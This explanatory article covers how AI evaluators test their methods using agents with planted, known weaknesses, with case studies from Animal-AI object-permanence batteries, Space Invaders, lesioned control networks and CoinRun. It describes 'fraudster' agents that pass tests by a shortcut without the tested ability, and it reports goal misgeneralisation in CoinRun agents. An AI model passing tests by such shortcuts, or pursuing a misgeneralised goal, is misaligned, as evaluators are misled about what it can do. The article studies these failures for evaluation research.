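# Synthetic agents with planted weaknesses as tests of how evaluators measure generalisation

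## Why evaluators build agents whose weaknesses they already know

A synthetic agent is an agent, or a simulated record of an agent's results, that researchers build with known strengths and weaknesses. Evaluators of artificial intelligence use synthetic agents to check their evaluation methods, meaning the whole procedures that turn an agent's results into conclusions about its abilities. For example, evaluators may conclude that an agent has a poor memory, or that it loses track of things once they are out of sight. They can look up whether that conclusion is true only if the agent is synthetic, because then its designer chose the weakness.

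The agents range from simulated animals in a virtual pen to robot arms and language models. Each has a policy, a mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. Training produces a learned policy. For instance, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the mapping over many trials towards actions that earn reward. Programmers don't write this policy by hand, and few can work it out by inspecting the trained network, so evaluators mostly study it by setting tasks and recording what happens.

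An instance is one concrete task with its own layout, distances, timings and objects. Instances built on the same experimental design form a task family (psychologists say "paradigm"). An agent that has learned to fetch a reward from behind a red wall, and then fetches one from behind a blue wall, has generalised within a family. To generalise across families, it would also have to find a reward that fell down a hole, or one that rolled away in the dark. Evaluators care about generalisation across families because the situations an agent meets in use rarely match the design of the test.

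Performance is what the evaluator scored, such as a pass on one instance or a pass rate over a thousand. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines capability as a latent, monotonic property of a system that explains and predicts success across tasks. "Latent" means that nobody observes it directly, and "monotonic" means that having more of it never makes success less likely. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that people often present benchmark results as direct measurements of capability when they are inferences. Treating a score as evidence of capability already assumes some theory of what being capable at the task means.

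A single pass or failure on a test does not establish whether an agent has a capacity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point using the distinction between competence and performance from cognitive science. A child may fail a test about other people's mistaken beliefs because she misread the question, and a language model may fail the same test because it cannot answer in the required format.

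### One behaviour, several causes

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023), a study from Cambridge and Valencia, opens with an agent in an arena with three walls and a reward hidden behind one of them. To get the reward, the agent must behave as though it still exists while out of sight, which psychologists call object permanence. The agent must also remember which wall the reward is behind as it travels, and navigate over ramps and around the wall to reach it. If the agent fails, a weakness in any of these three abilities could be the cause.

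A toy calculation shows how little the score alone settles. Suppose the agent passes only when all three abilities work, and each works independently of the others:

pass rate = p(permanence) × p(memory) × p(navigation)

If a task requires object permanence, memory and navigation, a 50% pass rate could come from an agent with perfect memory and navigation that treats the hidden reward as gone half the time. It could equally come from a forgetful agent, a clumsy one, or one that is about 79% reliable at each of the three. If the same agent passes 95% of the time when the arena's walls are transparent and only navigation matters, object permanence and memory together must account for nearly all the loss. Separating those two requires further tests that strain one more than the other, such as a longer wait before the agent may move. Burden and colleagues call this kind of reasoning triangulation.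 If an agent does well on hard navigation tasks and on memory tasks but fails when the reward disappears, poor object permanence is the likely cause.

Success is just as ambiguous. If a reward rolls left behind an obstacle and an agent walks forward, turns left and collects it, the agent may have tracked the reward, or it may have picked up a habit in training of going forward some number of steps and then turning left. An agent with object permanence could fail the same task by taking a roundabout route and running out of time. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that more than one theory fits the same behaviour.

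Robotics has a recent example of a failure that is hard to interpret. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) gave simulated robot arms a task with two upside-down mugs hanging above a surface and a ball under one of them. The mugs drop and cover the ball, and the arm has to lift the right mug. Five general-purpose policies scored between 0% and 0.3%. These scores are almost no evidence about object permanence, because none of the policies keeps any memory of earlier observations and their grasping is also unreliable. For comparison, the researchers had a separate grasping policy lift one of the mugs at random, and it succeeded 17% of the time. When a vision-language model first pointed to the correct mug, the figure rose to 28%. A random choice is right half the time, so 17% implies that the grasp itself works on roughly one attempt in three, and even a perfect chooser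 would score only about 35%. Choosing at random requires no memory, so missing memory cannot fully explain why the five policies scored so much lower.

In Minecraft, a block-building game that researchers use as a testbed, a language-model agent can succeed in reaching a diamond without having searched for it. These agents often act through ready-made tools. A call to mine diamond ore starts a routine that picks a matching block from the simulator's data, whether or not the agent has seen that block. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the worlds, agents and tools the same and changed only which facts the system could use. With the simulator's data available, three mid-sized models reached the diamond in 76% to 94% of runs. When the system could use only what had been in the agent's line of sight or what its own actions had returned, they reached it in 32% to 40%. For two models,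 removing only the line-of-sight rule closed 93% to 96% of the gap in score.

This is strong evidence about a cause, and the researchers could get it because the cause they suspected was in software they controlled. They would have no similarly direct way to switch off a turn-left habit inside a trained network.

### Checking the method on a known sample

More tests on the same agent rule out some possible causes of its failures, but the evaluator still cannot tell whether the method identified the right one. Burden and colleagues faced this problem in the first part of their study, where they used 69 simple tasks to estimate the navigation and visual abilities of 68 entrants to the Animal-AI Olympics, an open competition for agents in a simulated arena. One entrant, Juohmaru, passed 54% of the tasks, and its estimated abilities were 2.5 out of a maximum of 5.3 for navigation and 0.92 out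 of 1.9 for vision. These estimates look sensible, but there are no true values to check them against. The researchers knew nothing about the design of the entrants, and even Juohmaru's builders could hardly have supplied the true values, since a training run does not produce them.

They could at least test predictions, so they held back a fifth of the tasks, estimated abilities from the rest and forecast the results on the held-back tasks. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the tasks, these forecasts were more accurate than those based on the overall pass rate. Such forecasts are useful, but they can be right for the wrong reason. For example, if every reward in a set of tests rolls to the left, "this agent has object permanence" and "this agent turns left" predict the same passes, so evaluators can't distinguish the two explanations using tests held back from the same set.

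A planted weakness is a single deficit that a designer puts into an agent on purpose, so that evaluators have a known answer to check their methods against. The designer specifies the weakness in a failure profile, a rule that states which tasks the agent fails and how often, and this profile serves as the ground truth. For example, an agent might pass 95% of instances but only 10% of those that contain a ramp. The evaluator sees only the results and must infer the rule from them. How well a method does this is called its recovery. In the second part of their study, Burden and colleagues simulated the results of 30 such agents, and a separate team that had not seen the profiles tried to recover them using a statistical model called a measurement layout.

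An agent with a planted weakness tests an evaluation method much as a reference sample tests a laboratory instrument. Before using a new spectrometer on an unknown alloy, a chemist measures a sample of certified composition and compares the reading with the certificate. A wrong reading shows a fault in the instrument or in how she used it, but a correct one supports only readings on similar samples, since an instrument that measures steel correctly may still misread brass. Likewise, a method that misses a planted weakness has a fault its developers can look for, while finding the weakness gives them some reason to trust the method, but only for similar weaknesses and similar tests. How far that trust extends to learned policies depends on whether they fail in similar ways, which synthetic agents alone cannot establish.

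### Animal-AI and the object-permanence battery

The 30 agents were tested on tasks from Animal-AI, a three-dimensional virtual laboratory first released in 2019. It lets researchers test software with experiments that psychologists designed for animals. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a fenced arena of 40 by 40 units and an agent one unit across. The agent sees the arena in first person, so it can't see anything behind it or behind a wall. At each time step it takes one of nine actions, which let it stay still, move forwards or backwards, turn six degrees to either side, or move and turn at once. Touching a green ball earns reward, while touching a red "death zone" (also called lava) reduces reward and ends the episode. If there is a time limit, the reward also falls with every step. The experimenter sets the final reward needed to pass.

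Two features matter especially for object permanence. An experimenter can freeze the agent at the start of an episode, so it has to watch what happens before it can move. The experimenter can also turn the lights out, which sets every pixel of the agent's view to zero for a chosen number of steps.

O-PIAAGETS (Object-Permanence In Animal-AI: Generalisable Test Suites) is a battery of tasks for this arena, introduced in the 2022 workshop paper *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment*. It contains more than 13,000 instances that require object permanence. Burden and colleagues used three of its task families, in which the reward goes out of sight without the agent causing it.

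The three-cup tasks come from a test battery for primates, in which an experimenter puts food under one of three upturned cups and the animal gets one choice. In the arena, the agent watches a green reward drop behind one of three barriers and has to climb a ramp to reach it, sometimes past lava. The agent cannot go back over the ramp after a wrong choice, so it cannot pass by trying each place in turn. The selection includes 359 instances of these tasks.

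In the 191 grid tasks, the reward falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor, each deep enough to hide it, and the agent has to go to the right one. Adding holes lowers the chance that a random guess is right, from one in four on the smallest grid to one in twelve on the largest.

The chick tasks adapt experiments that Chiandetti and Vallortigara ran on day-old chicks. The reward rolls away in plain view, and then the lights go out. In the dark, it veers to one side and stops behind a wall. When the lights come back on, only one spot in the arena could be hiding the reward. The agent never saw it go there and has to work out the location by elimination. Only 36 instances are of this type.

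Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that each family of tasks blocks a shortcut that would work in another. An agent that doesn't understand that unseen objects persist can still do well on the cup and grid tasks by going to where it last saw the reward and searching from there. That strategy can fail in the chick tasks because of the blackout. An agent that always goes behind the largest wall will pass many chick tasks, but this strategy doesn't help when there are three equal walls or the floor is full of holes.

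Every family also has control tasks, which keep the obstacles and the reward in roughly the same places but leave the reward visible, with transparent walls, no walls, or holes too shallow to hide it. Separate basic tasks cover moving towards a reward, using ramps and avoiding lava. Psychologists can usually assume that an ape wants the food and can walk to it, but evaluators can't assume either about a trained network. Burden and colleagues report 2,188 unique instances across the tests, controls and basic tasks, although their published sub-counts add up to more.

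The controls' contribution is easiest to see in the results of agents that have played them. Voudouris and colleagues tested several trained agents on a different and larger selection of tasks from the same families, and gave a small subset to 30 children aged four to seven. They also hand-coded an agent that approaches any reward it sees, turns away from lava and walks around walls. It keeps no record of anything it saw earlier, so it lacks object permanence by design. One of the two trained agents below learned through PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the other through Dreamer-v3, which also learns to predict how its surroundings will change.

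| Instances passed (%) | Cup: control | Cup: hidden | Grid: control | Grid: hidden | Chick: control | Chick: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written agent, no object memory | 42 | 11 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
| PPO, trained on basic tasks | 5 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Dreamer-v3, trained on basic and control tasks | 1 | 0 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
| Children aged 4–7 | 47 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |

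The PPO agent passed none of the cup tests, but it also passed only 5% of the controls, where the reward was in plain sight. An evaluator can therefore learn very little from its failure when the reward was hidden. Dreamer-v3's drop on the grid, from 70% on the controls to 6% on the tests, is more informative, though this agent had trained only on the controls, so some of the gap may come from unfamiliarity with the tests. The children's low score on the cup controls is based on a single task that each child played.

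The hand-written agent is the only entry in the table for which the right answer is known. Its results on the grid clearly support that answer. On the cup tests it keeps about a quarter of its control score, not far from the one in three that guessing would give. On the chick tests it keeps about 70%, probably because its rule for walking around walls takes it to the reward by accident. An evaluator who had run only the chick tests might well have credited it with some object permanence. The chick family is also the smallest in the selection that Burden and colleagues used, with about one instance for every ten of the cup tasks.

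## Specifying the weaknesses

Written out in full, a failure profile gives the probability that an agent passes an instance, based on the instance's features. Agent 6, one of the 30 that Burden and colleagues simulated, has a profile that depends on a single feature:

p(pass) = 0.95 if the arena has no lava

p(pass) = 0.1 if the arena has lava

The rule uses only the features of an instance, so the designer can apply it to thousands of instances without specifying how the agent moves or why it fails on lava.

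Burden and colleagues describe their instances along 12 dimensions. Several concern the reward: its size, its distance, whether it lies to the left, to the right or straight ahead, whether the agent can see it when it has to choose, and how many other places it could be. Two concern hiding, namely whether the arena contains an occluder (an object that hides the reward) and how long the reward stays out of sight, from zero to four seconds. The rest are the presence of lava, ramps, platforms and transparent walls, and the colour of the occluder. A profile can use any of these, and it can have more than two levels:

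| Agent | Planted weakness | Probability of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Ramps | 0.95 without a ramp, 0.1 with one |
| 11 | Poor eyesight | 0.1 for rewards of size 0.5 or less, then 0.3 at size 1, 0.5 at 1.5, 0.7 at 2, 0.8 at 2.5 and 0.9 from 3 upwards |
| 12 | Bias to the right | 0.95 if the reward is on the right, 0.6 if central, 0.3 if on the left |
| 18 | Confusion when there are many hiding places | 0.95 with fewer than 3 other places, 0.75 with 3 to 5, 0.6 with 5 to 10, 0.3 with more than 10 |

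The bands for agent 18 overlap at five, but this has no effect here because the agent faces only 3, 7 or 11 other places, depending on the size of the grid. It passes with probability 0.75, 0.6 or 0.3, respectively.

### Four classes of agent

Burden and colleagues sorted their agents into four classes. The five reference agents have no planted weakness in a particular ability. Agent 1 passes every instance, and agents 2, 3 and 5 pass any instance with a probability of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. Agent 4 approximates a random walk. It passes about 3% of instances and does slightly better in arenas with few holes and little lava. Voudouris and colleagues also included random agents among their comparators when they tested trained networks, because a low score is hard to interpret without knowing how well random movement would do.

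The eleven "Achilles heel" agents (6 to 14, 17 and 18) have object permanence but are weak in some other way. Besides those in the table, they include a clumsy agent, one biased to the left, two that fail when the occluder has a certain colour, and one that confuses similar-looking hiding places. All of them fail some object-permanence tests, so an evaluator who takes such a failure to mean that an agent lacks object permanence will misjudge all eleven.

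The twelve context-specific agents (19 to 30) pass in some task families and fail in others. They represent a failure to generalise across families.

The two "fraudsters", agents 15 and 16, lack object permanence. Instead, they go to where they last saw the reward, a shortcut that fails only in some of the chick tasks, where it leads them into lava. Agent 15 passes every instance where the shortcut works and fails the rest. Agent 16 passes with a probability of 0.95 where it works and 0.25 where it doesn't. Their overall pass rates are 99% and 94%, both higher than agent 5's, and the analysts who saw only the results credited both with object permanence. The planted deficit shows in at most 36 instances, under 2% of the selection.

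The fraudsters also show that a pass rule differs from a diagnosis. An agent that has object permanence but walks into lava on the same few chick tasks because it loses its bearings in the dark would have exactly the same passes and failures as agent 15. The ground truth for a synthetic agent therefore includes both the pass rule and the designer's account of why the agent fails. Results can confirm the rule but may not settle whether the account is right, because different weaknesses can produce the same results.

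### A weakness that grows with time

Agent 17 has object permanence but a poor memory, so it does worse the longer the reward stays out of sight. Burden and colleagues give no probabilities for it, but a rule might set its chance of passing at 0.95 when the reward is hidden for up to one second, 0.7 for two seconds, 0.4 for three and 0.1 for four.

An agent without object permanence treats any reward it can't see as gone, so it would do badly after one second and no worse after four, whereas a forgetful agent would do worse as the wait got longer. Both agents pass when the reward stays in view, and both usually fail after a four-second wait, so only the short waits separate them. If every test in a battery hid the reward for four seconds, an evaluator couldn't tell the two agents apart. A designer who plants a memory weakness therefore has to include instances with waits short enough for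 the agent to succeed.

The designers were also unsure of the correct diagnosis. Their rules credit agent 17 with object permanence, but their table comparing planted with inferred profiles has "Yes / Maybe" under "Has OP?" for both agent 17 and agent 18. Burden and colleagues treat memory as one of the abilities that object permanence relies on, so whether an agent that forgets after two seconds "has" object permanence depends on the definition. An evaluator who reports slightly weak object permanence is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. This makes agent 17 a poor test of how well the method measures object permanence, though a good test of how well it measures memory. The designers could have avoided this by fixing the definition first, for example by counting only performance at the shortest wait as evidence about object permanence.

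### Weaknesses confined to task families

Burden and colleagues call the object permanence of Agents 19 to 30 "non-robust". Each agent passes the basic navigation tasks and one or two of the three families. Each combination of families has a deterministic version, which always passes inside its families and always fails outside them, and a noisy version, which passes with probability 0.75 inside and 0.1 outside.

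| Families passed | Deterministic agent | Overall pass rate | Noisy agent | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chick | 19 | 53% | 20 | 44% |
| Grid | 21 | 44% | 22 | 38% |
| Cup | 23 | 51% | 24 | 44% |
| Chick and grid | 25 | 73% | 26 | 57% |
| Cup and grid | 27 | 71% | 28 | 56% |
| Chick and cup | 29 | 80% | 30 | 62% |

The published descriptions of these agents contain errors that could mislead readers about the planted weaknesses. For agents 20, 22 and 24, among others, the list of rules gives 0.1 as the probability of *failing* outside their families. Agent 20 would then pass about 82% of all instances, but it actually passes 44%, which fits a 0.1 probability of passing outside its families.

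The paper also gives two conflicting rules for agent 23. In the main text, the agent passes 10% of the instances outside the cup family, but in the list of rules it passes none. The list must be right, because the researchers' forecasts of agent 23's results on held-out instances had a mean squared error of only 0.012. If the agent had passed a random 10% of the other instances, even a forecaster who knew the rule exactly would have had an error of about 0.05. The 10% figure applies to agent 24, the noisy twin of agent 23.

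The labels are a smaller problem. The list labels agents 19 to 25 "context-specific" and agents 26 to 30 "cognitive pathology", a fifth class that the paper never explains. Agents 25 and 26 are two versions of the same profile, so the two labels cannot reflect a difference in design.

A more serious question is which instances these agents fail. An agent with patchy object permanence ought to pass the controls in every family, but the overall pass rates show that these agents don't. The rates fit if the basic tasks make up about 24% of the selection, the cup family 27%, the grid family 20% and the chick family 29%, with each family including its controls. Agent 23 passes the basic tasks and the cup family, which together come to its 51%. If it failed only the grid and chick tests in which the reward goes out of sight, it would pass about 90%. (The same shares imply about 640 chick instances,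 roughly half the 1,231 in the published description. That would account for the surplus of 592 instances in the published sub-counts.)

Agent 23 fails to reach a reward in a shallow hole even though it can see the reward. Its results match those of an agent that can't handle grids at all, so an evaluator has good grounds for blaming its navigation. To plant object permanence that works only with cups, the designers would have needed a rule that makes the agent fail only when both the instance belongs to another family and the reward is out of sight.

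None of the 30 profiles covers the simplest way to lack object permanence. Such an agent would pass 95% of instances where it can see the reward and 10% of those where it can't, or about 72% overall. Without this profile, the set doesn't directly check the most basic use of the battery, which is comparing tests with controls.

### One score, several causes

Agents 2, 6, 19 and 23 pass 50%, 53%, 53% and 51% of instances, so they would be practically tied on a leaderboard. A developer would still need to fix something different in each. Agent 2 fails at random, and agent 6 fails because of lava. Agents 19 and 23 both pass the basic tasks and fail the grids, but they give opposite results on every cup and chick instance, which make up more than half of the selection. Although agent 6 shares the highest overall score, it would be the worst choice of the four for use in arenas that were all, or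 nearly all, full of lava.

Profiles with matching scores make the test of an evaluation method harder to pass by accident. Suppose a designer builds four agents with different weaknesses that happen to score 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. An evaluator who knows the four profiles could match each agent to its profile from the score alone. When the scores are equal, the evaluator can only tell the agents apart by which instances they fail. Agents 9 to 13 form another such group, all scoring between 59% and 63%. Their weaknesses are ramps, clumsiness, poor eyesight, a bias to the right and a bias to the left.

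Getting scores to match takes some arithmetic, because an agent's score depends on how often its weakness comes into play as well as on how severe it is. For a profile with two levels:

overall pass rate = s − (s − w) × f

Here *s* is the pass rate when the weakness doesn't apply, *w* is the pass rate when it does, and *f* is the share of instances where it applies. For agent 6, 0.53 = 0.95 − 0.85 × *f*, so about 49% of the instances must contain lava. The same calculation with agent 9's score of 61% gives about 40% for ramps.

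Agent 8 fails when the occluder is strongly green. Its rule has the same two probabilities as agent 6's, yet it scores 88% because strongly green occluders appear in only about 8% of instances. Even if it failed every one of those instances, it would still pass about 87% overall. To match agent 6's score, the designer would have to add more instances with strongly green occluders.

### Severity and noise

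Most of the planted weaknesses are severe. Every agent outside the reference class for which Burden and colleagues published probabilities loses at least 30 percentage points at its worst, and several lose 85. An evaluator needs few instances to detect drops this large, but a drop from 95% to 85% would be much harder to find. Real agents may well have weaknesses that mild. Recovering all the severe weaknesses is therefore little evidence that a method could recover a mild one.

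Noise affects how much an evaluator can learn from each result. Agent 19 never fails a chick task, so a single failure on one rules out its profile. Agent 20 fails a quarter of the chick tasks and 90% of the cup tasks, so no single result can rule out its profile, and a failure is only 3.6 times as likely on a cup task as on a chick task. For agent 6, a failure is 18 times as likely with lava as without, so the evaluator needs more instances from agent 20 than from agent 6 to reach the same confidence.

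Comparing paired versions of an agent is a sensible way to study the effect of noise, but the versions differ in more than noise. From agent 19 to agent 20, the pass rate inside the favoured family falls from 100% to 75%, the rate outside it rises from 0% to 10%, and the agent becomes unreliable at basic navigation. If an evaluator does worse on agent 20, the cause could be the smaller contrast between families, the greater randomness or the unreliable navigation.

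Work on language models has varied the probabilities more systematically. *EvalTree* (2025), which presents a method for profiling language models' weaknesses, includes a test with 10 planted weaknesses for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and WildChat10K, a collection of requests that people made to chatbots. For each benchmark, the researchers kept the weaknesses fixed and sampled three sets of synthetic results, using different settings for the probability distribution. This lets them see whether a method works only under favourable settings. Because the weaknesses range from broad to narrow, the test also checks whether a method can describe a weakness at the right level of detail, which the 30 agents mostly don't test. The level of detail matters because a model that is bad at mathematics needs different repairs from one that is bad at one kind of geometry problem.

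### Irrelevant features and combined weaknesses

Agents 7 and 8 have profiles that depend on the colour of a wall, even though colour has no bearing on whether an object behind the wall still exists. A trained network receives an image made of coloured pixels, so it could learn to avoid red walls if they happened to go with failure during training. Evaluators who list only the abilities a task seems to require would have no reason to check for this. Agents 7 and 8 test how well a method works when there is a cause its users didn't think of, and the analysts in this study had left colour out of their model.

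The rule for agent 7 is in doubt. In the list of rules, it passes with a probability of 0.1 if the arena contains lava or an occluder with a red value above 200 out of 255. Agent 7 would then tend to fail wherever agent 6 does, and on some other instances too, so it could hardly score higher than agent 6. But it scores 85%, against 53% for agent 6. A score of 85% fits a rule that applies to about 12% of instances. That rule may require both lava and a red occluder, or only a red occluder, which is how the researchers describe agent 7 when they discuss their forecasts. The correct diagnosis depends on which rule was used, since an evaluator who reports a weakness with lava would be partly right under the rule as written but wrong if only the occluder's colour matters.

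Agent 10 is the clearest attempt at a combined weakness. It has object permanence but lacks fine control. Its probability of passing is 0.5 on object-permanence tests with lava, depends on distance on grid tests, and is 0.8 on all other tests. The designers explain the distance rule by saying that the agent often falls into the wrong hole on its way to a further one, but in the published rule the probability of passing *increases* with distance, from 0.6 in steps of 0.1. Presumably they meant a decrease. If they coded the rule as they wrote it, agent 10 does better on distant holes, and an evaluator who correctly reported this would contradict the designers' description.

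Combined weaknesses are worth planting because real agents seldom have just one. However, it is easy to plant them so that no evaluator could tell them apart. If lava and red occluders always appeared together, an agent that struggled with lava, with red occluders or with both would produce the same results. The designer needs instances with lava alone, with a red occluder alone, with both and with neither, and enough of each to distinguish the pass rates.

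### Agents with nothing specific to find

A method that always reports some weakness will find many of the planted ones. Reference agents expose such a method, because any specific weakness it reports for them is a false alarm. Agent 1 is an easy check because it never fails, so there are no failures to misread. Agent 5 is a harder check because it fails one instance in ten at random, and random failures cluster. It should fail three or four of the 36 chick tests, but there is about a 6% chance that it fails seven or more, which would look like a weakness with that family. An evaluator who examines lava, ramps, distance, size, side and several other features has many chances to find such a cluster.

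The Achilles heel agents can also expose false alarms, because each has only the one weakness its designers chose. Agent 9, for example, has trouble only with ramps. An evaluator who reported trouble with ramps and a poor memory would have found the planted weakness, but would also have led a developer to try to repair a memory that works.

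## Building agents that have the chosen weaknesses

To turn a failure profile into results that an evaluator can analyse, a designer can simulate the passes and failures, write a policy by hand, restrict or damage a trained agent, or train an agent on tasks that teach it the wrong goal. These methods differ in effort, realism, and what the designer knows for certain about the finished agent.

### Simulating the results

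Burden and colleagues used the simplest method, which generates results without running any agent in an arena. For each instance, a program can look up the features, apply the agent's rule to get a probability of passing, and draw a random number to decide the result. In an arena with lava, for example, agent 6 passes if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.1. One agent's record covers all 2,188 instances, so 30 agents require about 65,600 draws.

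The researchers didn't use real agents because so many abilities affect performance on these tasks. They say in a footnote that it would be extremely difficult to create a varied population of agents with specific levels of each ability. Other results from Animal-AI support this. Agent 6 has to pass 95% of the arenas without lava, and it is hard to train an agent that competent. Voudouris and colleagues trained PPO and Dreamer-v3 for 25 million steps each and tested them on the 900 tasks from the Animal-AI Olympics. Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th out of 64 in the competition and PPO 61st, one place behind an agent that chose its actions at random. The winning entry had trained for 70 million steps. To plant a single weakness, a designer would probably need to start with an agent about as good as the winner.

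Simulation also takes little computing power. Burden and colleagues ran all their experiments, including the statistical analysis, on the free tier of an online computing service without a graphics processor.

The designer of a simulated agent writes a rule that sets its exact probability of passing each instance, but chance can make its actual results differ from the expected ones. Agent 20 passes each of the 36 chick tests with a probability of 0.75, so it is expected to pass 27, but anything from 22 to 32 would be unremarkable. An evaluator who sees 22 passes and estimates a 61% pass rate has read the record correctly. Designers should therefore keep the actual results as well as the rule, and compare the evaluator's conclusions with both.

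The main drawback of this approach is that it produces only scores. Agent 10 is described as falling into the wrong hole on the grid, but it never moved through the arena, so an evaluator has no path to examine. The draws are also independent. A real agent that gets stuck behind one wall will probably get stuck behind a nearly identical wall, so its failures cluster in ways that a list of features may not capture. A method that works well on independent draws could produce overconfident estimates for such an agent.

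Another limit affects the two fraudsters, agents 15 and 16. Their rules depend on whether heading for the reward's last visible location works in a given instance. The designers had no agent to run, so they had to work that out themselves.

### Writing the policy by hand

A scripted agent follows rules that a programmer wrote. Animal-AI comes with two kinds, one of which is the random-action agent. It picks one of the nine actions and repeats it for a few steps before picking again. In the experiments by Voudouris and colleagues, all nine actions were equally likely and the number of repeats averaged five. Users can make the agent favour certain actions, so they can bias it to the left by changing one setting.

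The heuristic agent is more capable. Instead of an image, it receives input from 45 rays spread over the 60 degrees in front of it. Each ray returns the type and distance of the object it hits. The agent heads for rewards that its rays detect. If it gets stuck, it moves forwards and to the left or right, with equal probability, until it is free. Voudouris and colleagues tested it on a foraging task in which a tree drops ten rewards. Over 100 episodes, its scores did not differ significantly from those of Dreamer-v3, which had trained on the task for a million steps. A few rules can therefore produce an agent that performs well enough on simple tasks to be given a planted weakness.

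A designer can plant a weakness by editing the agent's rules. Narrowing the fan of rays gives the agent a narrow field of view, and making it always turn left when stuck gives it a side bias. Agent 15's strategy would take a little more work. The environment can return the agent's own position, so a program could calculate where the reward was when a ray last hit it, store that location and steer the agent there. Running this program on the 36 chick tests would show which ones the strategy fails. If the program also deleted the stored location after two seconds, the agent would be forgetful.

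The designer of a scripted agent knows exactly how it works but has to run it to learn its pass rates, which can be surprising. For example, the hand-written agent often passed the chick tests even though it had no memory for objects.

Scripted agents can also have weaknesses that nobody planted. In another of Voudouris and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to press a button to release a reward. The rays detect the button but not which side of it to press, so the heuristic agent reaches the button and often fails to press it. After correction for multiple comparisons, its scores were not significantly better than the random-action agent's. An evaluator with only the scores might conclude that the agent couldn't find the button, or that it couldn't get around the walls on three sides of it. The researchers could explain the failure correctly because they knew what the rays detect.

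Hand-coding an agent takes time to program it and run each episode, but requires no training. The drawback is that a scripted agent is rigid and applies the same rule wherever the rule's conditions hold, although this probably makes its failures easier to diagnose than those of a trained network.

### Restricting or damaging a trained agent

Designers can get closer to learned behaviour by training an agent with limited perception or memory. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) did this to test an "observer" network that predicts what agents will do next from their observed behaviour. The agents moved through grid mazes containing a marked square and four objects. An agent earned the most by reaching the marked square before taking its preferred object. Taking any object ended the episode.

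The researchers trained three types of agent. Blind agents had a memory but received only their own previous action and reward. Memoryless agents saw the five-by-five window of squares around them, and their network turned each view directly into an action. The third type had both the window and a memory. For each type and each preferred object, they trained 20 networks from different random starting points, 240 agents in total. They trained the observer on half of these agents and tested it on the other half.

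This design guarantees the restriction, because a network with no memory can't carry information from one step to the next, however long it trains. The designer still has to find out how the agent behaves without memory.

Hiding one part of the input is a more selective restriction, and it is surprisingly hard to get right. Olson and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, wanted a flawed agent for the arcade game Space Invaders, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at approaching aliens and shelters under three barriers. The agent had to play well, and its flaw had to be hard to spot. They tried hiding five things:

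| What the agent couldn't see | What happened |
|---|---|
| Half of the screen | It played only in the visible half, which people easily noticed |
| The barriers | No effect, because it learned where they were |
| The bullets | It hid under the barriers for most of the game, which was also noticeable |
| The enemies | The researchers could not train it to play well |
| Its own ship | It scored about as well as a normal agent, and people could not spot the flaw by watching |

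The agent that couldn't see its ship took 160 million game steps to train, while the normal agent took 50 million frames. The extra training brought its score up to the normal agent's, so the score didn't reveal the flaw. The mask covered the region around the ship, but the agent could perhaps work out roughly where the ship was from the bullets it had fired, so the flaw may be narrower than not knowing the ship's position.

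Olson and colleagues used the two agents to test counterfactual explanations, which are game images altered slightly so that the agent would have chosen a different action. Of 30 people who watched a video of each agent, 17 correctly picked the flawed one, and 27 did after studying the altered images. None of them could say from the videos what the flawed agent was blind to, but 60% could afterwards. The clue was that the ship never moved in the flawed agent's images. Another 30 people saw real frames from earlier games instead of altered images, and their success rate fell from 63% to 47%, which was not a statistically significant change. The planted flaw let the researchers compare two explanation methods.

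The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers adjusted a setting of their method for the flawed agent so that its images would change visibly. Evaluators who didn't know which agent was flawed could not have done this. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) later tested a different explanation method on the same agent, so the work of training it served two studies. Again, the ship stayed still in the flawed agent's images and sometimes changed in the normal agent's.

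Damaging a network after training takes much less computation, since one trained agent can supply hundreds of damaged copies. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, trained networks on three control tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart, and balancing a pole on a cart. Each network had a layer of 400 units and a layer of 300. The researchers then set the output of a block of neighbouring units to zero for a whole episode, varying the block's size from 5% to 90% of a layer and moving it along the layer ten units at a time.

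Silencing 30% of the first layer usually hurt performance on both swing-up tasks but had no effect on balancing. Similar damage to the second layer severely hurt performance in nearly every case on the two tasks with a cart, but agents could often still do the pendulum task. Some damaged copies did better than the intact network. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer handles swinging up and the second handles moving the cart, but they warn that results from one kind of agent on three tasks may not apply elsewhere.

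A designer can choose exactly which units of a network to silence but can predict almost nothing about the agent's abilities from that choice. On the task of swinging up a pole on a cart, silencing units 100 to 119 made the agent fail, as did silencing units 270 to 289, but silencing most other blocks of 20 units made little difference. A designer who wants a particular weakness therefore has to make many damaged copies, test them all and keep the ones that fail in the right way. The designer then has to test the chosen copies again on new instances, because the best match among many candidates is likely to be partly luck.

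An evaluator can learn more about damaged agents than from their scores alone. Two of the copies each earned about half the normal reward on that task, but their movements and the activity inside their networks clearly differed. One balanced the pole briefly, dropped it and tried again, while the other lost control and left the pole spinning at high speed until the episode ended.

### Training on biased tasks

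A designer can also leave the network intact and change what it learns from. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In those levels, an agent that pursues the coin and one that runs to the end earn the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach, the agents often missed it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent's skills carry over to new situations, but it uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

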